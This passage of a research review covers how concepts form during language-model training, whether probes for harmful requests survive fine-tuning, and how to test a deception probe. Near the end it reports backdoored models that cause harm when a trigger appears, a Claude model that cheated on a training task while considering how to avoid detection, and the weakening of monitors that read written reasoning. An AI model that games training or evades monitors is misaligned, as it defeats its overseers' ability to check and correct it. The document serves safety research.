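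Li and colleagues reproduced the three stages in a much simpler model. The stages appeared only when some tokens were more common than others and the activations had fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens. The model learned to separate common tokens before rare ones, which may help explain why a word's frequency predicts so well how early a language model learns it.

The stages describe the whole model, so they don't show which concepts are forming. They can also recur, as they did late in OLMo-2 7B's training, so a contraction doesn't mean the model has stabilized. Concept Energy connects the loss to a particular concept, but researchers need a probe for that concept to compute it.

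### How much timing varies between training runs

Most estimates of when a model learns something come from a single training run, and another run might give different estimates by chance. To measure this variation in *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of each of five Pythia models, which have 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each copy started from different random weights and was trained on the text in a different order.

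Probes for seven properties of text, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic, began to improve around step 1,000 in all five model sizes, and most levelled off near step 10,000. The curves of probe scores correlated at 0.99 on average between sizes. That figure is probably somewhat inflated, because it pools all seven properties and some are easier to detect in every model. Still, small models seem to be a good guide to when slightly larger ones will encode ordinary linguistic properties.

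The probes' directions took much longer to settle. Late in training, they still shifted by about 20° between consecutive tested checkpoints, although some of this may come from fitting a new probe each time. The shifts roughly followed the learning rate, peaking near the end of warm-up and then declining over a long period. The training schedule may therefore affect when a concept's direction settles as much as the concept itself does.

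Copies that encode the same information at the same time can still give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the copies' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, possibly because all the copies at first preferred the same wrong answers. It then fell to about 0.5. If two copies would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. Trott also describes copies' predictions becoming more alike and then less alike, before slowly converging again. This later convergence is clearest in larger models.

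Van der Wal and colleagues also used statistics of the weights, such as their size and variance, to divide each run into five states. The table shows the average step at which runs moved from one state to the next, and how much that step varied between runs.

| Parameters | First change | Second change | Third change | Fourth change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
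| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

In the smaller models, the timing of these changes varies by at most a few thousand steps. In the largest, the timing of the first three varies by more than 20,000 steps, even though the table leaves out two runs of that size in which the loss suddenly jumped and performance suffered. Only one size varied this much, so it isn't clear whether timing becomes less predictable as models grow. The states describe the models' weights, so the times at which models learn individual concepts could vary more or less than this.

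The two failed runs moved into one of the states too early, long before their scores dropped. But van der Wal and colleagues could not use this as an early warning, because they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance from its sequence of states.

Gender bias was the closest van der Wal and colleagues came to studying an alignment-relevant concept. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models began to learn grammatical gender agreement and, at the same time, shifted abruptly towards preferring words for men over words for women. The bias scores varied a lot between runs, which the researchers attribute to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences between the models. If they are right, forecasting fairness would first require a better way to measure it.

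### What later training does to the activations

Li and colleagues also followed a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters through three stages of the training that turns it into an assistant. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned to favour the better of two answers, and finally received rewards for answers that a program could check. The effective number of directions rose during the first two stages and fell during the third.

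The third stage also made the model more likely to find a correct answer to a mathematics problem within 16 attempts but less likely to find one within 256, probably because its attempts had become less varied.

None of this shows whether a probe for harm would still work. RankMe depends only on how the variance is spread over directions, so rotating all the activations together would change the direction of every concept but not the RankMe score. Important information can also lie in directions with little variance. Pythia-1B's accuracy on a science test stayed at about 84% when Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance, but fell to 23%, about what guessing would give, when they kept only those ten.

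### Whether a probe still works after fine-tuning

The direct test of a concept's stability is to fit a probe to a base model and apply it unchanged to a later version. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did this with probes for harmful requests in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each base model had two later versions, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model.

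Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of prompts that contains harmless requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and harmful ones that share their alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" Each probe was tested only on types of prompt that it had not been trained on.

In the successors, the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes worked about as well as before. The chance that a probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one changed by −1.1 to +2.7 percentage points.

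A simplified calculation shows why a rotation of this size barely reduces the probe's accuracy. Suppose the two groups of prompts have bell-shaped scores whose averages lie 3 standard deviations apart. The probe then ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one 98% of the time. After a rotation of 30°, the distance between the averages along the old direction is 3 × cos 30°, or about 2.6, and the probe still ranks the pair correctly 97% of the time. The real probes did better than rotation alone would predict. In DeepSeek's models, they kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the groups, compared with the 82% to 86% expected from the angles.

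The probes were less good at distinguishing harmful requests from those that only sounded harmful. On a second collection of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. Their advantage over a classifier that saw only the text also shrank for some models, from at least 15 percentage points on XSTest to as little as 3. A probe can therefore keep working after further training and still be partly detecting alarming language rather than harm.

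Tsatsos could not test whether probes survive reinforcement learning, because the available models trained only that way had barely changed from their base models. Sparse autoencoders also transfer in many cases but not all. Tsatsos describes earlier work by Kissane and colleagues in which an autoencoder fitted to the base version of Mistral-7B preserved the chat version's predictions almost as well as one fitted to the chat version itself (98.85% against 99.01%). In a small Gemma model, the base autoencoder reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly.

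How well a probe carries over to an updated model also depends on the position where it is applied. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether probes for a text's authorship carry over from base models to their post-trained versions, in six model families. On the text's own tokens, the probes carried over almost fully. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, they carried over only partly, and for one Gemma model on newspaper text hardly at all. A monitor applied to the user's request may therefore need less refitting after an update than one applied where the model is about to answer.

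Some probes also keep working through long stretches of pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) examined probes that predict a partly trained model's benchmark performance. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5, a probe trained at step 200,000 of an Olmo 3 run still scored about 0.75 at the last checkpoint. The score of another kind of probe, which adjusts particular weights in the model, fell from 0.67 to 0.56 as those weights drifted.

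Transfer between unrelated models is harder, since their activations don't share a coordinate system. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman, 2026) used unlabelled text to map probes from one model to another. The simplest probes, which use only the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples, transferred best. Probes did not transfer better between models whose overall representations matched more closely.

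It makes sense to check that a probe generalises before reusing it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fitted truth probes to four sets of statements on an unmodified model, checked that the probes generalised, and only then applied the frozen probes to fine-tuned versions of the model.

### What research on children can contribute

A word's age of acquisition summarises data from many children. Researchers could similarly date a concept in models by reporting the training step at which half of a set of runs pass a test, along with the range across runs. *PolyPythias* offers a start, with ten runs per model size, but it covers only small models.

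Researchers measure children's understanding and speech separately, and they learn from the delay between the two. A single probe score for harm can't show such a delay. Psychologists also test a word's meaning at its boundaries, as Keil and Batterman did with "grandpa". XSTest's prompt about killing a Python process is the same kind of test.

Developers can't use children's ages of acquisition as a timetable for models, because models learn words in a very different order. There is also no fixed conversion between months and training steps, since children seem to learn faster with experience and models don't. Even if the orders matched, a child's age for "lie" would indicate when children say the word, but a developer needs to know when a model can recognise a lie.

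### Deception as an illustration

A developer might want to know whether a model has a usable concept of deception, meaning an attempt to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is false. The table gives a hypothetical plan for testing this.

| Property | What would count | Test | How the test could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | A probe separates deceptive from honest statements | Score the probe on new examples, and repeat the procedure on an untrained network | The deceptive examples may share a topic or style |
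| General | The probe works on unfamiliar kinds of deception | Train on some kinds and test on others | All the kinds may share something else, such as high stakes |
| Used | The model relies on this direction when it deceives | Remove the direction and compare the effect with removing random ones | The edit may damage the model's answers in general |
| Stable | The probe and the edit still work after more training | Apply both, unchanged, to later versions | The later version may deceive in ways that the old examples don't cover |

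The most useful examples for testing a deception probe are those where falsehood and deception differ, such as honest mistakes and misleading true statements. Someone who has broken a vase, for example, might say only that the cat was in the room. A probe that flags honest mistakes but misses the remark about the cat is detecting falsehood rather than deception.

Labeling examples of deception is also difficult. The easiest way to collect deceptive answers is to tell a model to lie, but a probe fitted to those answers may detect the instruction rather than the deception. If the developer instead labels every false answer as deceptive, the probe will learn to flag ignorance.

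Every test of this kind is worth repeating on an untrained network for comparison. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even experiments that alter activations can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

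Even an accurate probe could be hard to use if deception is rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and the probe catches 95% of deceptive answers but also flags 5% of honest ones. Only about 2% of the answers it flags would then be deceptive.

Tsatsos describes some related evidence from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied models trained to behave well until a trigger appeared and then to cause harm. They subtracted the average activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, and could use the resulting direction to detect when the trigger was present. It worked for models with different hidden goals if they came from the same base model, but not across base models. Behaviour deliberately trained into a model may be easier to detect than deception that develops by itself.

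The developer would get little help predicting when a model will learn the concept of lying. Words such as "lie" probably become readable within the first few billion tokens, as other moral words do. But counts of words or word pairs don't measure how often a text depends on what a speaker wants a listener to believe.

### How reliable the tools are now

The need for such monitors is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Monitors that read only what a model writes could therefore miss more.

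*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer tool that translates activations into a written description and checks how well the activations can be reconstructed from it. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives an example close to deception. When the model Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions of its activations mentioned ways to avoid detection. In another case, researchers used the descriptions to help find the training data that made a model answer English questions in other languages. This second case is stronger evidence for the method because the researchers could check the data.

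Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The tool starts its training with another model's guesses about what the activations mean. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced these guesses with implausible statements. The resulting tool reconstructed activations almost as accurately as tools that started from plausible guesses, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

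According to Lindsey, fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but turning activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, though its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
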